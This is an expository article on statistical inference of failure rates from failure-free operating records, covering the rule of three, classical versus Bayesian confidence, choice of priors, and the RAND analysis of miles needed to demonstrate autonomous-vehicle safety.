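# Inferring the failure rate of an AI system from operation without failures

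## What a record without failures can and cannot say directly

A failure-free record is a run of operation or tests in which a defined kind of failure never occurred. Inferring a failure rate from such a record is an old problem in statistics and reliability engineering. It arises wherever failures are rare and serious, such as in nuclear reactor shutdown software, aircraft controls, self-driving vehicles, and tests of whether a language model will give harmful answers. The obvious estimate, failures divided by trials, is zero, but hardly anyone believes that a complex system will never fail. Assessors therefore ask how large the failure rate could still be. Some answer from the number of trials alone. Others add a full statement of what they believed beforehand, take the worst case over every belief they cannot rule out, or restrict the claim to a limited period of future operation.

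Suppose a system has completed 10,000 trials without failing. An engineer or regulator assessing it may want to know the chance that it fails on the next trial, the chance that it completes the next 10,000 without failing, or its long-run failure rate. These questions have different answers, and the record alone is not enough to answer any of them.

### Trials, failures and the failure probability

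A trial is one unit of operation in the record, and the right unit depends on the system. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a reactor protection system, for which a trial is a "demand", meaning a set of sensor readings that calls for a safe shutdown. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats each mile that an automated vehicle drives as a trial. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor inside such a vehicle that either allows a planned movement or intervenes, and counts each of the monitor's decisions as one trial, however many camera and laser readings went into it. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*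 (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour for flight-control software, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

A careless choice of unit can inflate the number of trials in the record. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the example of an expert who tries to provoke a language model into a harmful answer with a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply. The hundred prompts count as one trial because they all belong to a single attempt.

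The assessor also has to define failure, and the definition can determine whether the record contains any. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles through June 2026 without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Over the same miles, its vehicles were in about 58 crashes in which anyone reported an injury, or 0.86 per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. The definition of a crash also varies between data sets. Operators of automated vehicles must report any contact that causes damage, whereas most statistics on human drivers are based on police reports.

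Rarer failures need longer records. The research organisation RAND put the rate for American drivers in 2013 at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. There were 32,719 deaths that year over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A distance long enough to learn something about the injury rate may therefore be about seventy times too short to learn the same about the death rate.

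For a language model, a failure is whatever the scoring rule flags. Kaur notes that a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers gives the same model a higher failure rate. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure when it happens. The vehicle monitor can fail by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. If it brakes and no accident follows, that does not prove braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad would settle such cases by reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, which itself requires a model.

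Given definitions of trial and failure, the failure probability p is the unknown chance that the system fails on one trial. When failures are rare and trials are miles or hours, p serves as a failure rate. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that a probability of failure still makes sense, because nobody knows beforehand which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise. So p depends on both the system and the mix of circumstances it meets.

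Every figure for p therefore refers to the conditions of use in which the system built up its record. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A failure-free record in one setting places no limit on the failure rate in another without some assumption that links the two, as Kaur shows for tests and deployment.

### How probable a clean record is

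The usual model treats the trials as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every trial has the same failure probability and no trial affects another, as with repeated tosses of one biased coin. For real systems this is an assumption, but it is reasonable when demands are far apart and each has no effect on the next, as with the reactor.

Under this model the system succeeds on one trial with probability 1 − p, and on n trials in a row with probability

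(1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np).

Viewed as a function of p, this expression is the likelihood of the record. The product np is the number of failures that one would expect in n trials. For 10,000 trials the formula gives these values:

| Failure probability p | Expected failures in 10,000 trials | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.0045% |
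| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

A clean record over n trials is strong evidence against failure rates well above 1/n, but it barely distinguishes between rates well below 1/n. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would complete 10,000 trials without failure only about once in 22,000 attempts, so a clean record of that length is good reason to reject that rate. Rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million both make a clean record over 10,000 trials very likely, and observing one favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.09. A system that cannot fail is certain to produce a clean record, but this is only 1% more likely than at a rate of 1 in a million.

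More trials lower this region but don't eliminate it. A system that fails once in 100,000 trials on average has a 36.8% chance of completing 100,000 trials without a failure, the same chance that a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has of completing 10,000. Kaur notes that, for a test of fixed size, a clean result therefore becomes less informative as the harm becomes rarer. A claim that p is far below 1/n must rest on something besides the number of trials.

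### Confidence bounds and posterior confidence

One way to get an upper limit on p from the likelihood is to find the value at which a record without failures would have only a 5% probability. Solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 gives a p of about 3 in 10,000, which is the 95% confidence bound (the "rule of three", 3/n). At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6 in 10,000.

If p were above the 95% bound of 3 in 10,000, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 trials. In the classical theory, p is fixed and the bound varies with the test results. As Littlewood and Wright explain, the 95% is the share of all such bounds that would lie above the true p. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below 3 in 10,000, although people often read the bound that way.

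A probability for p itself requires Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about p before seeing the record. They then apply Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each value of p by the likelihood of the record at that value and rescaling the results to add up to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior, and posterior confidence in a bound is the posterior probability that p lies below that bound. Zhao and colleagues say that the two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", even though decision-makers use either.

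Suppose that every system from supplier A is either sound, with a failure probability p of 1 in 100,000 per trial, or flawed, with p equal to 5 in 10,000, and that long experience shows that half are sound. A sound system passes 10,000 trials with probability 0.905, and a flawed one with probability 0.0067. Multiplying each by the prior probability of one half gives 0.4524 and 0.0034. The flawed share of the total is 0.74%, which is the posterior probability that a system from A with a clean record is flawed.

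Supplier B makes the same two kinds of system, but only one in a hundred is sound. The products are now 0.0090 for sound and 0.0067 for flawed, so a system from B with the same clean record still has a 42% chance of being flawed.

| After 10,000 clean trials | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% confidence bound on p | 4.6 in 10,000 | 4.6 in 10,000 |
| Posterior confidence that p is below that bound | 99.3% | 57.6% |
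| Expected value of p | 1.4 in 100,000 | 22 in 100,000 |
| Chance of no failure in the next 10,000 trials | 90% | 52% |

The confidence bound is the same for both suppliers because it depends only on the number of trials. This appeals to people who distrust priors, and their distrust is reasonable because assessors seldom have a supplier's track record in the tidy form assumed here. But an assessor can't tell from the bound alone that nearly half the systems from B that pass the test have a failure probability above it.

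The two kinds of confidence sometimes give almost the same number, which makes them easier to confuse. In the reactor example in Littlewood and Wright, the target was 99% confidence that the probability of failure was below 1 in 1,000. The classical calculation requires 4,603 demands without a failure. A Bayesian calculation requires 4,602 if it starts from a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. The agreement depends on the choice of prior.

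### A bound, an expected value and a forecast

The lower rows of the table contain three different claims about a system's future behaviour, and establishing one does not establish the others.

A bound on p limits the long-run failure rate at some level of confidence. The expected value of p is its average over the whole posterior, including values above the bound, and Bishop and colleagues show that it equals the chance of failure on the next randomly chosen demand. For supplier A, flawed systems make up less than 1% of those with a clean record, but they contribute more than a quarter of the expected value because they fail fifty times as often as sound ones. Littlewood and Wright therefore call it "dangerously misleading" to treat a system as if its failure probability were 1 in 1,000 merely because that is its 99% bound. The remaining 1% covers everything from 1 in 1,000 to certain failure,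 and the bound alone doesn't show where in that range p might be.

The chance of surviving the next m trials is a separate calculation again. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give it as a ratio of two averages over the prior:

P(no failure in the next m trials, given n clean trials) = E[(1 − p)^(n+m)] / E[(1 − p)^n].

The chance of getting through the next m trials without failure is the average of (1 − p)^m over the assessor's distribution for p. For supplier B and the next 10,000 trials, this is 52%, whereas putting the expected value of p into (1 − p)^m gives 11%. The expected number of failures in those trials is about 2.2, but a sound system from B will probably have none and a flawed one will have about five. This shortcut gives too low a chance whenever the assessor is unsure of p and m is greater than one, because the average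 of (1 − p)^m is then larger than its value at the average p. Bishop and colleagues reject a similar shortcut, in which an assessor takes a conservative figure for one demand and raises the corresponding chance of success to the power m.

For a critical system, the forecast may be the claim that matters most. Littlewood and Wright argue that users and regulators want to know how likely the system is to get through its working life without failure, and that a bound on p does not give this probability. In their reactor example, with the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure justify 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. The same record justifies 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be free of failures, but only 90% for the next 500 and 82% for the next 1,000.

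Under the same prior, the system with 10,000 clean trials has a 1 in 10,002 chance of failing on the next trial. The assessor can be 95% sure that its long-run failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The system has a 50% chance of completing another 10,000 trials without failing. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same result for a system that runs continuously. An observer who starts from ignorance and sees it work perfectly for any period should give it a 50% chance of doing so for as long again. However, few assessors would hold the uniform prior, because it implies that, before any testing, the system is as likely to fail on more than half of its trials as on fewer than half.

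## The view that only the count should matter: the rule of three and the billions of miles

Few assessors would defend the uniform prior, and some would rather not use a prior at all. They can report only the confidence bound, which requires just the number of trials and the fact that none of them failed. Doctors call a short form of this bound the rule of three. In 2016, two researchers at RAND applied the same calculation to automated vehicles and found that the required test distances were longer than any test fleet could drive.

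### Where the three comes from

For n trials, the equation for the 95% bound is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

A system whose failure rate equals the bound of 3/n fails three times in n trials on average, but has about a one in twenty chance of completing all n without a failure. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend using 3/n for more than 30 trials, although even at 20 trials it gives 15%, close to the exact value of 14%.

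For any other confidence level C, the multiplier 3 becomes −ln(1 − C).

| Confidence | Multiplier | Bound on p after 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to show p below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 in 10,000 | 693 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 1.39 in 10,000 | 1,386 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.6 in 10,000 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, whereas lowering the target for p by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

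Statistical software can give a slightly higher upper limit, with a multiplier of about 3.7 instead of 3. A standard 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but after a record without failures only the upper limit can be wrong, because a failure rate can't be below zero. The upper limit is therefore a 97.5% bound, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains.

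The rule became known through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 note by Louis, and retells the article's main example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The 95% upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. An agent as risky as the old one would get through 167 patients without a reaction 78% of the time, so the result is hardly evidence of an improvement. It would take 2,000 patients without a reaction to show with 95% confidence that the new agent is no worse.

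Eypasch and colleagues presented the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ran from 0.4% to 12% per operation, and the higher limit corresponds to only about 25 operations. They stress that a high limit from a short series means only that the series could not have ruled the danger out, not that the operation is more dangerous.

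### What the 95% means

An assessor who uses the rule makes a false claim only if p is above 3/n and the run has no failures. Whatever the value of p, this happens in at most 5% of runs.

That 5% is a share of all runs, including those with failures, but people often take it as a share of the clean runs. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice*, a paper on combining medical studies, for example, interprets the rule as a statement about 95 out of 100 studies that saw no cases. However, every clean run of n trials yields the same bound, so for any one system the bound is correct after all of its clean runs or after none of them. Across many systems, the share of correct bounds depends on how many of the systems were good to begin with, which is why 99% of the clean systems from supplier A had failure rates below the bound and only 58% of those from supplier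 B did.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson avoid the mistake in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. They write that after 100 patients without an adverse event, there is a 5% chance that a risk as high as 3% would have produced none. The 5% is the probability of the record, given a risk of 3%. The original wording, that "we can be 95% confident" that the chance is at most 3 in n, invites readers to take the 95% as the probability that the risk is that low. More than forty years after that wording appeared, Hanley (2026), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, acknowledges that users still misread confidence intervals despite all the warnings, and urges teachers to begin with a more direct approach.

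### The case for counting alone

The bound is attractive because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the system. A company that stands to profit from approval, however optimistic it is, can lower the bound only by completing more trials without a failure. The 5% limit on false claims also holds for every possible value of p, so it covers a new kind of system with no track record, where a prior would be hardest to justify.

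Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't settle the matter either. Winkler and colleagues tried several priors that statisticians commonly use to express ignorance. For the 167 patients, the 95% posterior upper bound on p ranged from 1.8% down to practically zero, depending on the prior. They conclude that assessors should put their real knowledge into the prior, but a sceptic could just as well conclude that a regulator should keep priors out of the calculation.

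The bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, and putting that figure into Bayes' rule gives a chance of just under 2% that the baby has the disorder. Their own estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. Using the upper bound made the disease seem less likely, so an upper bound on p is cautious only when the danger is that p is high.

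Quigley and colleagues add that combining several such bounds in one calculation compounds the pessimism. For comparing risks they prefer an estimate of 2/(5n), derived by minimising the largest expected error. In one of their examples, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees none among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the hospital's risk. Their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. That is too generous, because a hospital whose risk was still 1% would have a 61% chance of seeing no such deaths among 50 patients. The bound is uninformative here because 50 patients are too few to show much, and a lower estimate based on the same patients has the same problem.

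### How far a vehicle would have to drive

By the end of 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own without a death. At 95% confidence, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its death rate at 230 per 100 million miles, more than two hundred times the rate for human drivers. In the 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock took as benchmarks the American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and calculated how many miles would be needed to support three kinds of claim.

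The simplest claim is that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than the human rate, based on a record with no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock use the exact formula

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

which at 95% confidence gives 275 million miles. They imagine a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. It covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need 12.5 years. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level the distance falls to about 64 million miles.

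Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound, because real vehicles will have fatal crashes. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have three deaths over that distance on average, and only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet 20% safer would have a 9% chance of having none, and one ten times as safe would have at least one death about a quarter of the time. A fleet at least as safe as human drivers would therefore probably fail this test unless it were far safer than they are.

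Their next calculation allows for deaths and gives the time needed to measure the vehicle's own rate to within 20%. The precision depends on the number of deaths, because a count of x varies by chance by about √x. At 95% confidence, the required number is (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. If the true rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, which the imagined fleet would need 400 years to drive.

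The claim that matters most to the public is that the vehicle is safer than a human driver. Suppose it is 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock first calculate that the expected result would just reach statistical significance at 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43, which is just low enough to reject the hypothesis that the fleet is no safer than human drivers.

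But 43 is only the average, and in about half of all such trials the same fleet would by chance have more deaths and fail to show its advantage. Statisticians call the chance that a test detects a real difference its power, and here it is 50%. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising the power to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. The fleet would then have about 99 deaths where human drivers would have 124, a gap large enough that chance would usually not hide it. Both mileage figures use 95% confidence, which limits the risk of approving a vehicle that is no better than human drivers, but the longer test also lowers the risk of rejecting one that is better.

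The table gives the distances for all three benchmarks and the time the fleet of 100 would take to drive them. The entries for injuries and crashes at 50% power come from applying Kalra and Paddock's formula to the corresponding rates.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
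| Own rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers, 50% power | 5 billion (225 years) | 70 million (3.2 years) | 28 million (1.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers, 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The number of expected events is the same across each row, whatever the kind of event. Reported injuries are 71 times as common as deaths and reported crashes 174 times as common, so the distances shrink by those factors. The shortest distances are the least realistic, because they apply only if no such events occur. Google's fleet, for example, had 11 crashes in its 1.3 million miles, two of them with injuries.

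The safer a fleet is, the more miles it takes to estimate its death rate. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would have to drive 88 billion miles to record the 96 deaths needed to estimate its rate precisely enough. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, however, takes fewer miles when the advantage is larger. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate with 80% power, which is nearly 10,000 years of driving for the imagined fleet. For an improvement of 90%, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives only 70 million miles, but that figure can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. The formula relies on an approximation meant for more than 30 failures, and a fleet that safe would probably have none in 70 million miles.

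According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a 2017 RAND report held that a 10% improvement over human drivers could justify earlier deployment if the systems kept improving. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating a 10% improvement with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles of driving.

The human benchmark is uncertain. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and one study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Treating the human rate as an estimate rather than a known value would require even more miles. Showing only that the vehicle is at most slightly worse than a human driver could require fewer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and will need other evidence, such as simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies.

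### Whether the argument is mistaken

Critics have called this reasoning statistically flawed, and they are right on one detail. Deaths are not independent events, because a single crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes are the better unit. The United States had about 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2015. Using that rate raises the required failure-free distance from 275 million to 291 million miles, which slightly strengthens the conclusion.

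A more substantial objection is that the rates of minor and fatal crashes are correlated. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, and minor crashes are common enough to count within a few million miles. This is sensible, but it depends on the ratio of deaths to injuries. Human drivers have about one death for every 71 reported injuries. If automated vehicles had the same ratio, an upper limit on their injury rate would also give one on their death rate. If their ratio were five times as high, a fleet with half the human injury rate would kill two and a half times as many people per mile as human drivers do. A vehicle that rarely bumps into anything in slow traffic but occasionally fails to recognise a pedestrian at speed could have a ratio that high. Ruling this out requires a belief about how the vehicle fails, which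 someone who wanted only the count could not use.

Critics also ask whether the average human driver is the right standard, since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A stricter standard would require more miles without a failure. For instance, removing 30% of the deaths from the benchmark would raise the required failure-free distance to about 390 million miles.

In December 2025 the RAND study came up again on the System Safety mailing list. Koopman (2025), who has written books on the safety of autonomous vehicles, called it dated in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He pointed out that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier miles, and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering human baseline. Counting alone does not prevent that kind of bias, because an interested party can still choose which roads, crashes and drivers to compare,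 even though the multiplier 3 is fixed.

Jones (2025), in the same discussion, called the study's assumptions simplistic and suspected that its numbers were picked to fit a conclusion. Jones also complained that the study did not connect those numbers to human accidents. That is wrong, because all three benchmarks are rates for human drivers. Ladkin (2025) did not find the questions or the arithmetic outdated, although the study omits earlier work on aircraft by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Ladkin thought that a Bayesian version would give similar results. It does with a uniform prior, but it may not if the assessor has good reason to trust the system beforehand.

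Strigini (2025) defended the conclusion. The calculation assumes that the vehicle and its use, including the roads and the pattern of driving, stay the same. If distance without accidents is then the only evidence, it takes a very long time to support a claim of acceptable safety. Strigini granted Koopman's point that these assumptions are normally wrong, but considered the calculation useful because it treats every mile as relevant, which is the assumption most favorable to a safety claim. A company whose mileage is too short even under these assumptions has claimed too much. However, enough miles under these assumptions would not establish safety if the assumptions were false.

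Jones then accepted the figure of 8.8 billion miles but objected to the 400 years, an estimate based on a fleet of only 100 cars. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Kalra had made a similar point in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), where she noted that 10,000 cars would take six weeks to drive the 275 million miles that take 100 cars more than 12 years.

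We can therefore learn little from the RAND study's figures in years about what a large fleet could show, but its figures in miles still hold. Strigini replied that the study assumes a small test fleet because it concerns the decision to allow mass operation in the first place. A regulator who permits 100,000 cars to gather evidence has already made that decision. Strigini compared the decision with certifying an airliner. Most large types turn out to have low accident rates, but at certification the regulator has to judge whether this particular type will be an exception.

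A large fleet would at least reveal a very dangerous vehicle quickly. A fleet with ten times the human death rate would have a death about every 9 million miles on average, long before it reached 275 million. One that was only slightly worse than human drivers could go much further before anyone noticed, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

Strigini does not think assessors should rely on the count alone, because no one would develop a vehicle without extensive precautions, and these give some reason for confidence before the first mile. It is more useful to calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence, which may be very little. In Littlewood and Strigini's aviation example, the target is an accident probability of one in a billion per hour. The rule of three would require 3 billion accident-free hours, or about 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft, and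 the few hours flown before certification barely change the assessor's initial belief. In later work on automated vehicles, Strigini similarly found that strong claims remain hard to support and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it.

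## The view that a complete prior should be stated, and how much the answer depends on it

If confidence after a clean record depends so heavily on confidence beforehand, an assessor can state the earlier confidence openly and apply Bayes' rule. A full Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every range of values that p could take. With this analysis, the assessor can answer any question about the system's future failures. But after a record without failures, priors that all look reasonable can lead to very different answers.

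### What a complete prior offers

Littlewood and Wright favour the Bayesian approach mainly because it provides a proper theory of prediction, which classical statistics lacks. To predict the chance of surviving the next 10,000 trials, a classical assessor has to pick one value of p, the failure probability per trial, and calculate as if it were true. After 10,000 trials without failure, the usual estimate of p, failures divided by trials, is zero, which gives a 100% chance of survival. Using the 95% upper confidence bound on p gives 5%. A Bayesian assessor avoids this choice by averaging the prediction over the whole posterior.

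Unlike the rule of three, a prior can also take in evidence other than the count. Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, suggests basing the prior on expert opinion, computer simulations and earlier experiments. This advice is for engineers who work on products such as missiles and medical devices, which cost too much to test often, and many modern systems never fail in the tests they do get. For safety-critical software, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add long successful use elsewhere, code that engineers have already analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process.

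In the example of the new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues take the old agent's risk of 15 in 10,000 as their expected value for the new one. They assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times the old agent's. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, the 95% posterior bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% that the rule of three gives. When they vary the weight of the prior from the equivalent of one earlier patient to 5,000, the bound never rises above 0.4%. They think it is better to be "candid than conservative", meaning that an assessor should report what is known about the risk and leave the caution to whoever makes the decision.

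### The Beta prior and the rule of succession

Most such analyses use a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1),

where the assessor chooses two positive numbers, a and b. Multiplying this by the likelihood of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, gives another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b. The expected value of p, which is also the chance of failure on the next trial, is then

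a / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b earlier trials, of which a were failures. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for a record without failures. Agresti, in a history of the subject, traces the general form, (failures + 1)/(n + 2), to Laplace in 1774.

Laplace used the rule to calculate that if the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds that it will rise tomorrow are about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule suits an observer who knows only that success and failure are both possible, but engineers who have built and inspected a system know much more.

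The rule has a simple derivation that also gives the chance of surviving for longer periods. Under the uniform prior, p is like a point that lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial is another random point, which counts as a failure if it lands to the left of p. A clean record of n trials means that p is the leftmost of n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the leftmost, so this has probability 1/(n + 1). For the record to stay clean through m more trials, p must be the leftmost of n + m + 1 points, which has probability 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives

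P(no failure in the next m trials) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

For m = 1, the chance of failure is 1/(n + 2), as before. For m = n, the formula gives the familiar even odds of lasting as long again without a failure. For m = 10n, the chance of no failure is about 1/11, or 9%.

*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) develops Bayesian formulas of this kind for software testing. The formulas combine random test results with prior assumptions about p and information about how often each input occurs in use, so an assessor can adjust the estimate if the expected pattern of use changes.

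Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 clean trials used routine inputs and 1,000 used unusual ones, the same proportions as in operation. With a separate uniform prior for each group, the expected failure probability is 1/9,002 for routine inputs and 1/1,002 for unusual ones. The average, weighted 90% and 10%, is 2.0 in 10,000 for the whole system. If half of all inputs became unusual, it would rise to 5.5 in 10,000.

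However, a single uniform prior for the whole system gives an estimate of only 1.0 in 10,000 for the same record and the original pattern of use. Splitting the inputs into two groups doubled the estimate, because each uniform prior adds the equivalent of one failure. Splitting them into ten groups, each with plenty of trials, would multiply it by about ten. An assessor who knew nothing about the system would have no reason to prefer one of these divisions to another.

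### Four priors and one record

The choice of scale causes a similar problem. Agresti recounts that R. A. Fisher objected to uniform priors because they lead to different results on different scales. Someone who knows nothing about p presumably knows nothing about its square root or its logarithm either, but a prior that is uniform on any one of the three is not uniform on the other two.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a way round this. *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008) explains that he derived priors from the statistical model of the data, using Fisher information, which measures how well the data can distinguish between neighbouring values of p. A prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information represents the same beliefs whichever scale the assessor starts from. For i.i.d. trials, this prior is a Beta distribution with a = b = 1/2, which adds the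 equivalent of half a failure in one trial. When p is small, it spreads belief almost evenly over the square root of p.

People who think of failure rates in powers of ten might prefer a log-uniform prior, which is flat in the logarithm of p. It gives the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 the same probability as the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. This prior needs a lower cut-off, and the table uses two different values, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion.

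| After 10,000 clean trials | Uniform | Jeffreys | Log-uniform, cut off at 1 in a million | Log-uniform, cut off at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that p is below 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 33% | 56% |
| 95% posterior bound on p, per 10,000 trials | 3.00 | 1.92 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Expected value of p, per 10,000 trials | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chance of no failure in the next 10,000 trials | 50% | 71% | 83% | 94% |
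| Chance of no failure in the next 100,000 trials | 9% | 30% | 43% | 78% |

For a Beta prior with a long clean record, the forecasts follow from a simple approximation:

P(no failure in the next m trials) ≈ (n / (n + m))^a.

With a = 1, the probability of no failure is 1/2 over a further period as long as the first and 1/11 over one ten times as long. With a = 1/2, which is the Jeffreys prior, the probabilities are the square roots of these, 0.71 and 0.30. The system then has an even chance of running without failure for a further period three times as long as the first.

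The 95% bounds differ by a factor of about six, which may be tolerable if the assessor only needs to know roughly how bad the system could be. The spread in the forecasts for 100,000 trials is less tolerable, because they range from probable failure to probable success on the same evidence.

The cut-off in the log-uniform prior matters because, without one, the prior would cover infinitely many powers of ten between p = 1 and p = 0. A clean record hardly reduces the probability of those far below 1/n, so all the posterior probability would move towards p = 0, and the upper bound would fall towards zero too. With a cut-off at one in a million, the prior covers six powers of ten. A clean record of 10,000 trials makes most of the four above 1 in 10,000 very unlikely and barely affects the two below. With a cut-off at one in a billion, there are five powers of ten below 1 in 10,000 instead of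 two, which halves the upper bound and raises the chance of running another 100,000 trials without a failure from 43% to 78%. Moving the cut-off to one in a trillion would lower the bound further, to 0.31 in 10,000, but 10,000 clean trials can't help anyone decide which cut-off is right.

### Why more clean trials do not settle it

In most statistical problems the prior matters less as data accumulate. If a system fails 100 times in a million trials, the expected value of p is only 0.5% higher under the uniform prior than under the Jeffreys prior. But if it never fails, the expected value is twice as high under the uniform prior, whether the record contains a thousand trials or a billion. A longer record lowers the 95% upper bound under both priors, but the bound under the uniform prior stays more than 50% higher. The chance that the system runs as long again without failing stays at 50%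 under the uniform prior and 71% under the Jeffreys prior.

A failure-free record of length n, however long, barely distinguishes between failure rates well below 1/n, so the posterior keeps the shape of the prior there. An assessor who uses a longer record to make a stronger claim, such as a smaller upper bound on the failure rate or a longer future period without failure, again relies on the untested part of the prior.

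With the log-uniform priors, further data can even widen the disagreement. After 10,000 clean trials, the two cut-offs give an 83% and a 94% chance of surviving another 10,000. After a million clean trials, they give a 22% and an 89% chance of surviving another million. The assessor who chose one in a million has ruled out any lower failure rate, so however many successes are observed, this prior can never give more than a 37% chance of surviving another million trials.

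The four priors give closer answers if the claim stays fixed while the record grows. After a million trials without a failure, all four give at least a 98% chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures.

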